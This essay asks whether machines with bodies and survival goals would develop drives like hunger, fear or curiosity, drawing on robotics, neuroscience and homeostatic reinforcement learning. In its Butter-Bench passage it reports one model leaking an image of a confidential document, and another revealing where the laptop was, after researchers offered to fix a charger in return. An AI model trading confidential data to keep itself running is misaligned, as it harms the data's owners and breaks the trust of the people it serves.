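# Would an embodied AI given the goal of survival develop human-like drives?

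## What would count as a human-like drive in a machine?

A robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery stops cleaning and drives back to its charger. A hungry animal also stops what it is doing to look for energy. Robotics, neuroscience and artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in software, robots or chemistry) all bear on how similar these behaviors are. The broader question is whether a machine that has a body and must keep itself running would develop anything like hunger, fear, curiosity, attachment or ambition.

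Few people would call a robot vacuum hungry when it returns to its dock to recharge. In the simplest design, the program switches from cleaning to docking when the battery voltage drops below a threshold. It gives charging no more priority at 5% than at 15%, and if a chair blocks the dock, the docking routine fails and the battery runs out.

A machine that talked about its distress would not thereby show that it had a human-like drive. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put large language models (programs that generate text and can choose actions by doing so) in charge of a small wheeled robot and asked it to deliver butter around an office. During early development, the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running down. The model in charge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, was repeatedly given the same instruction to redock. At first it replied soberly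 that it should check that the dock was visible and try once more. Some twenty attempts later it was producing pages of mock panic, including a therapy session for "docking anxiety" and a musical about failing to dock. This looks like distress, but the battery reading stayed at 19% throughout, so the model had no information that its need for power was growing, only a lengthening transcript of failed attempts. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode in newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 did use more capitals and emojis after each failure.

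### Drive, motivation, preference and feeling

The question is difficult partly because researchers disagree about what "motivation" means. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) note that some use the word for any immediate push to act, and others only for the pursuit of goals. Four claims about a machine need separate words, because evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of the next.

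A drive is an internal state that grows with a need, pushes behaviour towards meeting it, and subsides once the animal or machine has met it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge (2012), in *Contributions of Philip Teitelbaum to affective neuroscience*, describes a housefly with one reflex that starts it eating when it lands on food and another that stops it when its stomach is full. Even the balance between these two reflexes is a drive of a sort.

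The psychologist Philip Teitelbaum thought this standard was too easy to meet and proposed a stricter test for motivation: the animal must be able to learn a new response, such as pressing a bar, to reach its goal. The experimenter chooses the response arbitrarily, so evolution cannot have wired it in beforehand. On this account, the fly has a drive but no motivation, and the vacuum cleaner has at most a drive.

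Preference is a lasting tendency to choose one option over another that withstands disturbance but can change with experience. It doesn't have to serve a bodily need, and distinguishing it from habit requires separate tests. Feeling is conscious experience, such as the unpleasantness of hunger, as opposed to the state that makes an animal look for food.

There is decent evidence that motivation can change without a matching change in pleasure or mood. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reports that rats with almost no dopamine in their brains showed normal facial reactions of pleasure to sweet tastes but lost all "wanting" to eat. In another experiment, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. They poured more of a fruit drink, drank more and offered to pay more for it after the happy faces, and did less of each after the angry ones,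 but their ratings of their own mood did not change.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux does not accept the lesson. He holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling, and that what people say about their feelings is the best evidence of one. Berridge replies that people often misreport their own reactions, and that computer programs might soon talk movingly about sunsets without enjoying them. Even on LeDoux's view, speech is good evidence because the speaker has a brain like the listener's. A language model has no such brain, and it learned to write about distress from people who had felt it. So the docking musical is very weak evidence of feeling and, given the 19% reading, poor evidence of a drive too.

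### Working criteria

The fly sets the bar too low for a comparison with humans, so the criteria below fold in Teitelbaum's test.

1. The behaviour varies with an internal state. In the same room, with the same objects in view, the machine acts differently on a full battery and on a flat one.
2. The push grows with the need, rather than switching on at a threshold.
3. It competes with other drives. A robot that is both low on charge and overheating has to give something up.
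4. It recruits newly learned means, including ones that no designer supplied.
5. It subsides when the machine has met the need.

Berridge describes an experiment that shows how strong the first of these can be. Rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant they were about to get a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they recoiled from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' bodies of sodium, a condition the animals had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked it before they had tasted the salt again. A change inside the body had reversed the value of a cue they had already learned. Similarly, a robot that had always avoided the boiler room because it overheats there would head straight for it on its first cold night.

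The fifth criterion should be applied loosely. When experimenters fed dogs a full day's calories through a vein, the dogs went on eating their usual meals and became obese. Applied strictly, the criterion would imply that dogs do not get hungry. Berridge concludes, more sensibly, that a need state works mainly by making the relevant goal more attractive, with taste and other cues contributing much of the effect, and that relief from the need is a surprisingly weak reward by itself. The same test is easy to run on a robot. Experimenters can top up its battery by cable while it is away from its dock, and see whether its behaviour depends on the charge or on the act of docking.

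It would start to make sense to call a robot vacuum cleaner "hungry" if it skipped the far corners at half charge and stopped cleaning at a tenth, balanced the risk of a flat battery against the risk of an overheated motor, and learned to push open a door blocking its way to the dock. It would also have to stop seeking the dock after charging, though none of this behavior would show that it felt anything.

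### Four ways to give a machine the goal of survival

Engineers can give a machine the goal of survival in at least four ways, which differ in what ends up inside it.

The most direct way to give a machine a drive is for its designer to name the quantities it must regulate. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions such as energy or temperature within the range the body can tolerate. *Drive States*, a Noba psychology textbook module, uses a thermostat as its example. If the dial is at 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the thermostat detects the difference and runs the heating until the room reaches 20, the set point. In a robot, battery charge might be the essential variable, an internal quantity that must stay within limits or the system fails. Sensing that charge is interoception, the sensing of one's own body rather than the outside world. The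 designer has chosen what counts as a need and, in the simplest machines, how the machine responds to it.

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions increase its total numerical reward, so its response is not fixed in advance. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left, towards the charger, or right, towards a blank wall, and gets 1 point for reaching the charger and 0 otherwise. It keeps an estimate of each turn's value, starting at 0, and after each try it moves the estimate for that turn a tenth of the way towards the points it received. Three left turns raise the estimate for "left" to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, while "right" stays at 0. If the robot usually takes the turn with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other, it will soon be heading for the charger, though nobody programmed the route.

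The reward function is the rule that determines how many points the robot gets. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that standard theory leaves this rule to the designer. If the robot gets a point each time it docks, the best policy may be to back off and dock again all day. If it gets a point for every minute its battery has charge, docking repeatedly earns nothing extra. The designer can also make the reward depend on the state of the body, so that the same amount of charge earns more points when the battery is low.

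Selection works on a population. An evolutionary algorithm generates many variants, scores them, copies the better ones with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats this for many generations. Batali and Grundy simulated a world with 16 states, each written as four binary digits, in which an agent has four actions that each flip one digit. A state with exactly two 1s adds a point to the agent's fitness, a state with three or four 1s subtracts a point, and the other states have no effect. An agent in state 0111 therefore gains a point by flipping one of the 1s and loses a point by flipping the 0. The agents are not given the rule, but those whose inherited networks happen to flip the right digits leave more descendants. Selection for staying alive works the same way. It need not produce individuals with any internal state that concerns staying alive, because a lineage that happens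 to stay near a charger can survive without one.

The remaining way is to give the goal to a planner, a program that works out steps towards a stated goal. Its instructions may include "keep yourself running". Or they may not mention survival, but the task may require it, since a robot with a flat battery can't deliver butter. Charging is then an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues only because it helps to reach another. The *Butter-Bench* robot is an example of this second case. Its standing instructions described it as an office manager with a tray and no arms, and did not mention survival; charging came up as part of particular tasks.

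Sharrock and colleagues then ran the robot's battery low, led the model controlling the robot to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger in return for pictures of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent an image, possibly because it had not understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the screen but revealed the laptop's location. Attributing either result to the low battery would require making the same request to a fully charged robot.

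All four arrangements can produce the same trip to the charger, so watching the trip isn't enough to tell which one produced it. Removing the goal would give better evidence. A planner may stop charging as soon as someone deletes the sentence about survival. A reward learner will probably keep turning left for a while after the points stop, until new experience lowers its estimate. An evolved agent that does not learn keeps its disposition for life, and a thermostat holds its set point until someone turns the dial. The arrangements can also be combined. Selection can shape what a learner finds rewarding, and Batali and Grundy argue that in animals it must have done so, because pleasure and pain are not things an animal could discover in its environment.

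### The human yardstick

Hunger and thirst alone would be a poor standard for human-like drives. *Motivated behaviour*, a University of Sussex textbook chapter, notes that people eat for reasons other than a lack of nutrients, and that much of human motivation does not regulate anything.

The best-known list of human needs is the pyramid that the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943. It rises from bodily needs through safety, affection and esteem to self-actualization, the fulfilment of one's creative potential. *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues, 2010) rebuilds it on evolutionary lines. The new version keeps bodily needs, self-protection, affiliation and status, and puts finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting at the top. Later motives add to earlier ones rather than replacing them. It removes self-actualization on the grounds that creative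 work mostly brings status and mates. *What Happened to Self-Actualization?* (2010), a commentary in the same journal issue, calls that removal premature.

Curiosity is the more serious gap for machines. Kenrick and colleagues discuss the urge to master new problems mainly under status, but they accept that a general inclination to seek new information could help an animal find food and avoid danger. If so, it should appear early in life and count as a separate motive. A robot alone in a building has no status to gain but might still benefit from knowing where the sockets are, so curiosity is included here. The full list has seven items: bodily needs, self-protection, curiosity, affiliation, status, mating and parenting.

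Harry Harlow's work with rhesus monkeys counts against the idea that the later items would grow out of the first. Mid-century behaviourists thought that a baby gets milk from its mother, comes to associate her with food, and so ends up wanting company. If that were right, a machine that can learn and has to keep its battery charged might become attached to whoever plugs it in. But monkeys that Harlow raised in isolation preferred a soft, cuddly surrogate mother even when all their milk came from a wire one nearby. Kenrick and colleagues read this, together with later findings about the brain, as support for separate motives that follow separate rules. Harlow's results don't prove that learning could never produce attachment in a machine, but they remove the main reason for expecting it by default.

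A goal of survival also differs from what shaped human drives. Evolution favoured whatever raised inclusive fitness, an organism's relative success at passing on its genes, whether through its own offspring or by helping relatives to reproduce. Staying alive is a means to that end, and animals sometimes sacrifice it to reproduce. Salmon typically die after putting all their energy into a single mating. Men take more physical and social risks for status when they are thinking about mating. An animal doesn't need to know what its drives are for. Birds, for example, start migrating in response to shortening days.

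A machine that aims to keep itself running therefore has reason to develop only some of the drives on the list. Bodily needs and self-protection carry over most easily, perhaps along with the human tendency to err towards false alarms, since a needless retreat usually does less harm than a missed threat. Curiosity should help wherever the surroundings hold chargers or hazards that the machine has not yet found. Affiliation and status make sense if others control something it needs, much as hunter-gatherers share food so that others will feed them in a bad week. Mating and parenting use energy and add risk without extending a lone machine's running time. They could return through selection in populations where agents copy themselves, because a lineage whose members shorten their lives by copying can displace one whose members merely last.

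## What do robots with built-in needs show?

Engineers began building machines with something like bodily needs in the late 1940s. The designer of each machine chose which quantities it had to regulate, as the designer of a thermostat does. These machines are relevant to whether an embodied AI would develop human-like drives because some of their behaviour followed from that choice without anyone specifying it.

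### Ashby's homeostat

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished his homeostat in March 1948. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb control units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's position set the current its unit sent to the other three, and the currents from those units turned the magnet, so nudging one magnet disturbed all four. The essential variables were how far each magnet was from its central position.

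Suppose magnet A swings to the right, and its current pushes magnet B to the right, and B's current then pushes A further right. Both magnets keep moving until A passes its limit. A switch in A's unit then steps to a new setting, which randomly changes how strongly and in which direction the incoming currents push A. If the magnets still move away from the centre, the switch steps again. Eventually it reaches a setting in which B's current pushes A back towards the centre. The magnets settle, and the switch stays at that setting until something upsets the balance.

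Ashby set the homeostat's limits and made it try new settings when a limit was crossed, but he didn't choose the arrangement it ended up with. This partly meets the requirement that a drive should recruit means no designer supplied. (Ezequiel Di Paolo later used the same idea in simulated robots to ask when a habit amounts to a preference.) The homeostat still falls short of a drive because it does nothing about a growing deviation until the limit is crossed, and then it tries settings at random. An animal that looked for food this way would starve, because random search becomes far too slow as the number of units grows. If a random setting had an even chance of steadying each unit, all four would be steady about once in 16 tries, but a hundred units would be steady about once in 10^30.

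### Walter's tortoises

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter wanted to see how much lifelike behaviour he could get from very few parts. By December 1949 he was showing the press two three-wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Each had a photocell that turned with the steering, a shell that closed a switch when it hit something, and two valves to amplify the photocell's signal. In the dark a tortoise crept in loops while the photocell swept the room. A moderate light stopped the steering and sent the tortoise forward at full speed. A very bright light started the steering again, so it veered away.

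Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger in a hutch. When his robot tortoise had a fresh battery, its valves amplified strongly, so the lamp registered as too bright and the tortoise turned away. As the battery ran down, the amplification weakened until the same lamp registered as moderate and the tortoise drove in. The charger held it there until the battery was full, and then the lamp repelled it again.

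This scheme is elegant because the tortoise has no battery gauge and no set point. A weak battery changes how the tortoise responds to the lamp, much as sodium depletion made a repellent lever attractive to Berridge's rats. The scheme is also indiscriminate, since a weak battery would make the tortoise more likely to approach any bright lamp, whether or not there was a charger beside it.

The roboticist Owen Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, went through the surviving notes, photographs and film of Grey Walter's tortoises and found no record of the whole recharging cycle ever succeeding. Carnegie Mellon University's page *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, however, describes the tortoises dancing near the hutch until their batteries ran low and then going in. A BBC newsreel shows Elsie heading straight for the hutch, but somebody had almost certainly disabled its steering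 for the shot. Walter wrote that most tortoises, left alone, would run out of power on the way. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch never had a charger.

Holland confirmed much of Walter's account. Long-exposure photographs, taken with a candle on the tortoise's back, show the looping search, the runs towards a light and two successful entries into the hutch. They do not clearly show a tortoise avoiding a light because it was too bright, the reflex that recharging depends on. In one photograph Elsie circles a lamp at a distance, which Walter's institute described as a search for the best level of light. Holland points out that the robot could equally have been heading for the lamp and missing it.

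He is also doubtful about the most famous claim, that a tortoise recognised itself in a mirror. In principle, the tortoise's headlamp went out whenever its photocell detected light, so the lamp's reflection would make it switch off and on and the robot jig. But in the surviving photograph, the brightest thing in the mirror is the candle, which stayed lit whatever the tortoise did.

### Choosing between two needs

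A robot tortoise had one need, but a machine with two can satisfy one and "die" from neglecting the other. Researchers call the simplest version of this the two-resource problem, and the ethologist David McFarland and his colleague Emmet Spier analysed it for robots and animals in the 1990s. The robot has two deficits, say hunger and thirst, which both grow all the time. Food and water are in different places, and the robot dies when either deficit reaches its limit.

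Always serving the larger deficit can be fatal because the robot may switch between needs too often, which is called dithering. Suppose hunger and thirst each grow by 12 points during the walk between food and water, and a bite or a sip removes 10. If the robot leaves the food after one bite because thirst is now the larger deficit, and leaves the water after one sip for the same reason, each round trip adds 24 points to each deficit and removes only 10. The opposite mistake is to stay at the food until thirst reaches the limit.

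The usual remedy is to let the robot's surroundings affect the choice:

motivation = deficit + (deficit × cue)

The cue measures how strongly the robot perceives the relevant resource, from 0 to 1. With a hunger of 0.6 and no food in sight, the motivation to eat is 0.6. With a thirst of 0.4 and a water cue of 0.8, the motivation to drink is 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72, so the robot drinks even though it is hungrier than it is thirsty. If hunger and the water cue stay the same, it keeps drinking until thirst falls to about 0.33, then eats. Because the cue multiplies the deficit, a robot with no thirst ignores water.

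Designers choose even how a robot's hunger competes with its thirst. Avila-García and Cañamero (2005), in *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures*, multiply the cue by a weight, α, between 0 and 1. The example above assumes that α is 1. If α is 0.6, the motivation to drink drops to 0.592 and the robot looks for food instead. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes another rule, in which the robot ignores a need below a fixed level and adds the stimulus to a need above it. If that level is 0.5, the thirsty robot ignores the water, and if it is 0.3, drinking scores 1.2 and wins easily.

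Avila-García and Cañamero tested their version on a small Lego robot that needed "heat" from bright patches on the floor and "food" from dark ones. It managed alone, but when a second robot with the same needs was added, the two pushed each other off the patches, and a robot could keep using whatever patch was at hand until it died from neglecting its other need. The researchers then added a simulated hormone that rose when the robot was close to death or saw its competitor. The hormone reduced α, which made the robot attend less to what was in front of it and more to what it lacked. At some levels, the hormone also switched off the robot's response to its own bumpers.

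The robot now left its patch and drove at the competitor. If it was in no danger of dying, its bumpers stayed off and it shoved the other robot. If it was in some danger, the bumpers worked and it backed away. Avila-García and Cañamero note that an onlooker could call the first behavior "aggression" and the second "fear". They are right to attribute these words to an onlooker, because the difference between the two behaviors depends only on whether one sensor is working.

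Their second experiment arguably produced something closer to fear. The robot was given a third need, bodily integrity. Collisions with a "predator" robot reduced its integrity, and time in a nest restored it. Seeing the predator released a hormone that faded by half about every nine seconds. At its peak, the hormone added 0.5 to the damage that the robot registered, so an undamaged robot behaved as though it had lost half its integrity. It stopped feeding and returned to the nest, often long after the predator was out of view. This internal state outlasts its trigger, competes with hunger and changes what the robot does next. However, it still comes from a rule that the designers wrote for this particular threat.

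### Pleasure and persistence

Lola Cañamero returned to the problem with Matthew Lewis in *Hedonic quality or reward* (2016), using a small humanoid robot called Nao. The robot had deficits of energy and hydration, which it reduced by reaching for red and green balls. Lewis and Cañamero compared three fixed values of α with one controlled by a simulated "pleasure hormone". Each bite improved the robot's condition and so released some of the hormone, which drained away within seconds. The easy arena had both kinds of ball in plain view, while the divided arena had a box in the middle, with food on one side and drink on the other. Each of the four settings had ten runs of up to six minutes per arena. Discomfort runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is death.

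| α | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, divided arena | Deaths, divided arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Set by "pleasure" | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 of 10 |

At 0.1 the robot left each ball too soon, and both deficits grew until one killed it. At 0.6 it was the most comfortable robot on average, but it died more often than at 0.35. Lewis and Cañamero explain that it spent longer on its smaller need while the larger one approached the limit, which they describe as a kind of risk-taking. The explanation is plausible, though the difference between four deaths in ten runs at 0.6 and two at 0.35 could easily be luck. The difference between nine deaths at 0.1 and two at 0.35 is much harder to attribute to luck.

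The pleasure hormone changed how the robot behaved, but it did not keep the robot alive especially well, and the researchers had not tuned it to do so. With a fixed α, a robot that persists at a meal is also easily distracted by food it doesn't much need, because one number governs both. The hormone was high only during and just after eating, so the robot stuck with a meal it had started but was not so easily distracted while searching. The program did not directly set how persistent or opportunistic the robot was.

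In a further experiment, drink was scarce, and in some runs drinking released extra pleasure hormone regardless of how much the drink replenished. In those runs, average discomfort fell from 57.6 to 50.1, and deaths fell from four in ten to one in ten. Attaching the extra pleasure to the plentiful food also helped a little, which the researchers had not expected. A robot that overate became so much thirstier than it was hungry that it drank for longer when it found water.

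Calling this variable "pleasure" overstates what it does. Berridge's rats could like a taste without wanting to eat, but in the Nao the supposed liking only strengthens wanting. The experiment supports the idea that a signal like pleasure could be useful to a body with several needs, but it doesn't show whether the robot enjoyed drinking.

### When the set point is wrong

A need that nothing can satisfy produces stranger behaviour. *A Robot Model of OC-Spectrum Disorders* (Lewis, Fineberg and Cañamero, 2019) builds on the psychiatrist Roger Pitman's theory that obsessive-compulsive disorder comes from an error signal that no action can bring to zero. For example, a person washes their hands, still feels contaminated, and washes again. Experimenters can't easily alter such a signal directly in an animal, but in a robot they can do so by changing a number.

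Small wheeled robots in one study had to maintain their energy, their general integrity and their integument, or skin. They could groom to restore their skin, but grooming also caused some damage. The review *Neurorobotic Models of Neurological Disorders* reports that when the researchers raised the target value for the skin, the robots groomed more, and many ran out of energy and died while grooming. If skin condition cannot exceed 100 and the target is 120, for example, even a perfectly groomed robot still registers a deficit of 20, which keeps driving it to groom. A mildly raised target, however, improved the robots' average well-being.

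In *A Robot Model of Stress-Induced Compulsive Behavior* (2019), Lewis and Cañamero kept the target unchanged and used simulated stress to produce the compulsion. Confinement raised the robot's stress and prevented the robot from meeting its needs. The unmet needs caused more stress, which stayed high after the confinement ended.

These robots behave less sensibly than a thermostat, which makes them look more human. One badly chosen parameter can cause a robot to groom itself to death, so that it seems to care intensely about its skin.

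### Needs that somebody chose

Some designers have given robots needs unrelated to survival. Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s, had drives for company, stimulation and rest. It looked for people when it had been alone too long and withdrew when they overwhelmed it, though being alone did not affect its power supply. Breazeal included the social drive so that people would interact with Kismet somewhat as they do with an infant. The social robot in *Context-Awareness and Biologically Inspired Behaviour Based on Attention Mechanisms* similarly has simulated needs for feeding and entertainment, to make it seem alive and get users to look after it.

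Robots built to want company can't be evidence that a machine would come to want it. The same problem applies, less obviously, to the robots that have to survive. The Nao meets most of the criteria for a drive, but largely because its motivation formula builds them in. Its persistence, opportunism and risk-taking are the real findings, because they arose from two deficits, a few cues and an arena. The Nao also never had to find a new way to get a drink. Teitelbaum would have set that test, which requires an agent that can learn to regulate its body.

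The Nao did not need the drink either, since the green balls gave it no power. The experimenters recharged its battery between runs, and the battery's charge did not affect its hunger. Walter's tortoises, despite their failures, were closer to animals in this respect, because the battery they had to recharge was the one that powered them. If Lewis and Cañamero had deleted the hydration variable, the Nao would have ignored the green balls and come to no harm.

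## Can an agent learn to act hungry, thirsty or cautious from a reward for staying alive?

In the Nao experiments, the designers wrote a formula for the robot's hunger and a rule that turned hunger into reaching for a ball. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the designer still decides what the body needs but writes no such rule, so the agent has to learn by trial and error how to meet those needs. Its reward is how much closer its body's state moves to its set points.

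*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) develops the standard version as a theory of animal behaviour. It revives the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 idea that rewards work by reducing a drive. Critics of Hull pointed out that animals become attracted to a light that predicts food, even though the light doesn't reduce their hunger. Reinforcement learning can explain this attraction because the agent learns to assign some of a meal's value to whatever came before it.

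### Relief as reward

Keramati and Gutkin call the distance from the set points D, for drive, and define the reward for an action as D before it minus D after it. Take a body that needs energy and water, with a set point of 1 for each. A simple distance adds up the squared gaps:

D = (1 − energy)² + (1 − water)²

Suppose a meal adds 0.2 to energy and a drink adds 0.1 to water.

| Energy, water | Action | D before | D after | Reward |
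|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.9 | Eat | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.4, 0.9 | Drink | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | Eat | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The hungry agent earns twenty times as much from eating as from drinking. When its energy is 0.9, the same meal raises it to 1.1, which is just as far from the set point of 1.0, so the agent earns nothing. Eating therefore earns less when the agent is full, without a separate rule for this.

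It is less obvious that collecting these rewards keeps a body healthy, since an agent might starve itself to get more relief later. Discounting, which reward learners normally use, prevents this by making later rewards count for less. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 10%. Suppose D starts at 0.4 and the agent can reach its set points in two steps by any of three routes.

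| D along the route | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward, no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 → 0.1 → 0 | 0.3 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.39 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 → 0.3 → 0 | 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 → 0.9 → 0 | −0.5 + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.31 | 0.4 |

The general formula is:

total reward = starting D − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of every later D)

The agent can't change its starting distance, D, so it can raise the total only by keeping the later distances small. Without discounting, the term in brackets disappears from the sum, and the agent has no reason to avoid the route that nearly kills it.

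Keramati and Gutkin think this explains why animals discount the future, since animals that didn't would not stay healthy. That conclusion seems too strong, because it depends on defining reward as a change in D. An agent that lost D points at every step would prefer the direct route even without discounting. The proof also covers only routes that end at the set points, so it leaves out agents that die on the way.

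### Caution and anticipation

Rewarding an agent for reducing its squared distance from a target energy level also makes it cautious. Suppose the target is 1, its energy is 0.6, and it can have either a certain meal of 0.2 or a coin toss between 0.4 and nothing. The certain meal earns a reward of 0.12. The coin toss supplies the same amount of food on average, but it earns 0.16 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.08. Keramati and Gutkin gave a simulated agent a choice of two compartments with the same average payoff, and it learned to prefer the steadier one.

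This kind of caution isn't always good for survival. For example, an agent might have an energy of 0.1, expect to lose 0.3 overnight, and die if its energy reaches 0. It would certainly die if it chose a safe meal worth 0.15, but would have a 50% chance of surviving if it chose a 50% chance of a meal worth 0.3. Judged by the next meal alone, the safe option still scores higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.23. An agent that also took the overnight loss into account could learn to gamble.

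Designers can also set an agent's response to danger directly. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, describes agents whose internal state controls how much they experiment. One setting makes a failing agent stick to what it knows, and another makes it try more things. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* describes a lizard-inspired agent with a "cautious" version, which its designers set to put security above its other needs.

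Whether needs compete also depends on how distance is measured. With squared distances, thirst does not change the reward for food. Keramati and Gutkin use a broader family of distances, in which they raise each gap to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that raises energy from 0.4 to 0.6 brings a reward of 0.20 if water is at 0.9 but only 0.07 if water is at 0.2. Severe thirst makes food less rewarding here, as it does in animals, but Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of exponents to fit such findings.

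Anticipation is more impressive because the agent must deliberately move away from its set point. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

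Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this in simulation. When the agent saw the cue, it could start warming itself or do nothing, and an hour later the simulated ethanol cooled it. Warming up early slightly reduced the agent's reward but avoided a larger loss later, so the agent learned to warm itself in advance, which a thermostat that responds only to the current temperature could not do.

The same logic allows other detours, such as fever, an example from Yoshida and colleagues' 2025 review of the theory. Fever takes the body away from its normal temperature but helps it fight infection. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated agents with several needs responded to sparse resources by stocking up on one before setting off to find others. The researchers found these strategies with optimal control and evolutionary algorithms, so the results show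 what good regulation looks like rather than what a learner would discover.

An agent also can't learn that a body temperature of 45°C is fatal by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its set point and let it move one unit up or down at a time. Across a million trials, it never went more than 40 units away, because long runs of outward steps are unlikely and each outward step is penalized, which makes the agent less likely to repeat it. But this works only if danger increases gradually, since an agent that steps off a cliff gets no small penalties beforehand.

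### Bodies that learn to feed themselves

Those simulations had no limbs, but the roboticist Naoto Yoshida and his collaborators have applied the theory to bodies that must also learn how to move. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues trained agents to control continuous movements using only rewards that the agents computed from their own bodily state. They compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies, and the reward based on the difference in D worked best.

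One likely reason is that, under the alternatives, an untrained agent could do better by dying quickly. Suppose an agent loses D points at every step, and D can't exceed 1. If D stays at 0.3 for a hundred steps, the agent loses 30 points, but if it dies within ten steps, it loses at most 10. With the difference reward, the agent loses nothing while D stays at 0.3, and loses 0.7 points if D rises to 1. The agent also gets the difference reward as soon as it eats, which makes it easier to learn what helped.

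*Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, a 2024 paper in *Neural Networks*, extended this work. Yoshida and colleagues write in the review that whole-body movement appeared as a side effect of regulating the body, because the agent needed food to correct its internal state and had to move to get it. They also cite another 2024 paper, which applied the method to a real robot, as evidence that it can work outside simulation.

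The best-documented of these experiments is a foraging study, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, in a walled field with ten red food balls and ten blue ones. Each colour supplied a different nutrient. The robot's level of each nutrient had a set point of 0 and fell slowly, and the robot died if either level went above 1 or below −1. Starting at the set point, it could survive for about five and a half minutes of simulated time without eating.

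The robot sensed its posture, the distance to the nearest ball of each colour in every direction, and its two nutrient levels. It could not walk at first, and nobody programmed its gait, its route or its choice of food. After up to 150 million training steps, it walked to the balls and tended to choose the colour that supplied the nutrient it was short of.

The researchers then changed the robot's metabolism but kept the same reward. In one version, a surplus of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other. Robots with this metabolism ate both colours, but only when they were short of both nutrients. In another version, one nutrient stayed constant whatever the robot ate. The three metabolisms produced three eating patterns that biologists had already measured in locusts.

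This is good evidence that a simple reward can produce varied behaviour when the body varies. The match for the third metabolism is less surprising, since a robot has no reason to regulate a nutrient that never changes. The researchers calculated their results only from robots that survived the 8,000-step test. A robot that ate nothing would have died during the test, so the results cover only competent foragers and don't show how often training failed.

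Agents can learn more elaborate behaviours than walking to food. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that agents in Crafter, a survival game, learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters from a homeostatic reward. An agent could learn to build shelters simply because injuries move it away from a set point, even though the behaviour looks a lot like self-protection.

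### A point for every step alive

All these rewards specify more than survival. A bare survival reward would give the agent 1 point for each step it survived and would have no set points.

In principle, a reward for staying alive could still produce something like hunger. Suppose the agent earns one point per step, the discount factor γ is 0.99, a meal postpones death by 100 steps, and no other food is coming. The meal is worth about 0.4 points to an agent 500 steps from death and about 38 points to an agent 50 steps from death. Food becomes more valuable as the agent gets closer to starving, even though the designer never specified how much energy is enough.

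But an agent would have trouble learning this. It gets 1 point whether it eats or walks into a wall, and it can only find out that eating mattered by living longer than it otherwise would have. In the foraging study, a well-fed robot was more than 6,000 steps from starving. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a death that distant has almost no effect on the value of the robot's current action. The difference reward would give the same robot points the first time it happened to run into a ball it needed.

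The two rewards also favour different behaviour. If the charger is always available, an agent with an energy of 0.05 is as well off under the bare reward as one at 0.9. If the charger sometimes fails, the agent would do better to keep a reserve. The size of the reserve it learned to keep would be its nearest equivalent to a set point, and would be stronger evidence of emergence than anything a drive-reduction reward can provide. But an agent whose body used no energy and faced no hazards could earn the full reward by standing still.

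This comparison is based on arithmetic. The 2021 study compared homeostatic rewards with one another, so it doesn't show how much worse a bare survival reward would do in the same body.

A useful robot would also have a job, so its designer would have to decide how much weight to give its bodily state relative to the task. Candia-Rivera suggests subtracting a weighted penalty for bodily deviation from the task reward, and argues that this may stop success at the task from making up for severe internal instability. A weighted penalty alone doesn't guarantee that. If delivering a parcel earns 5 points and draining the battery loses 3, the robot will deliver the parcel and drain the battery. The designer would need to make the penalty much larger near the limit, or ensure that a robot that dies loses the reward from many later deliveries.

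### Overeating

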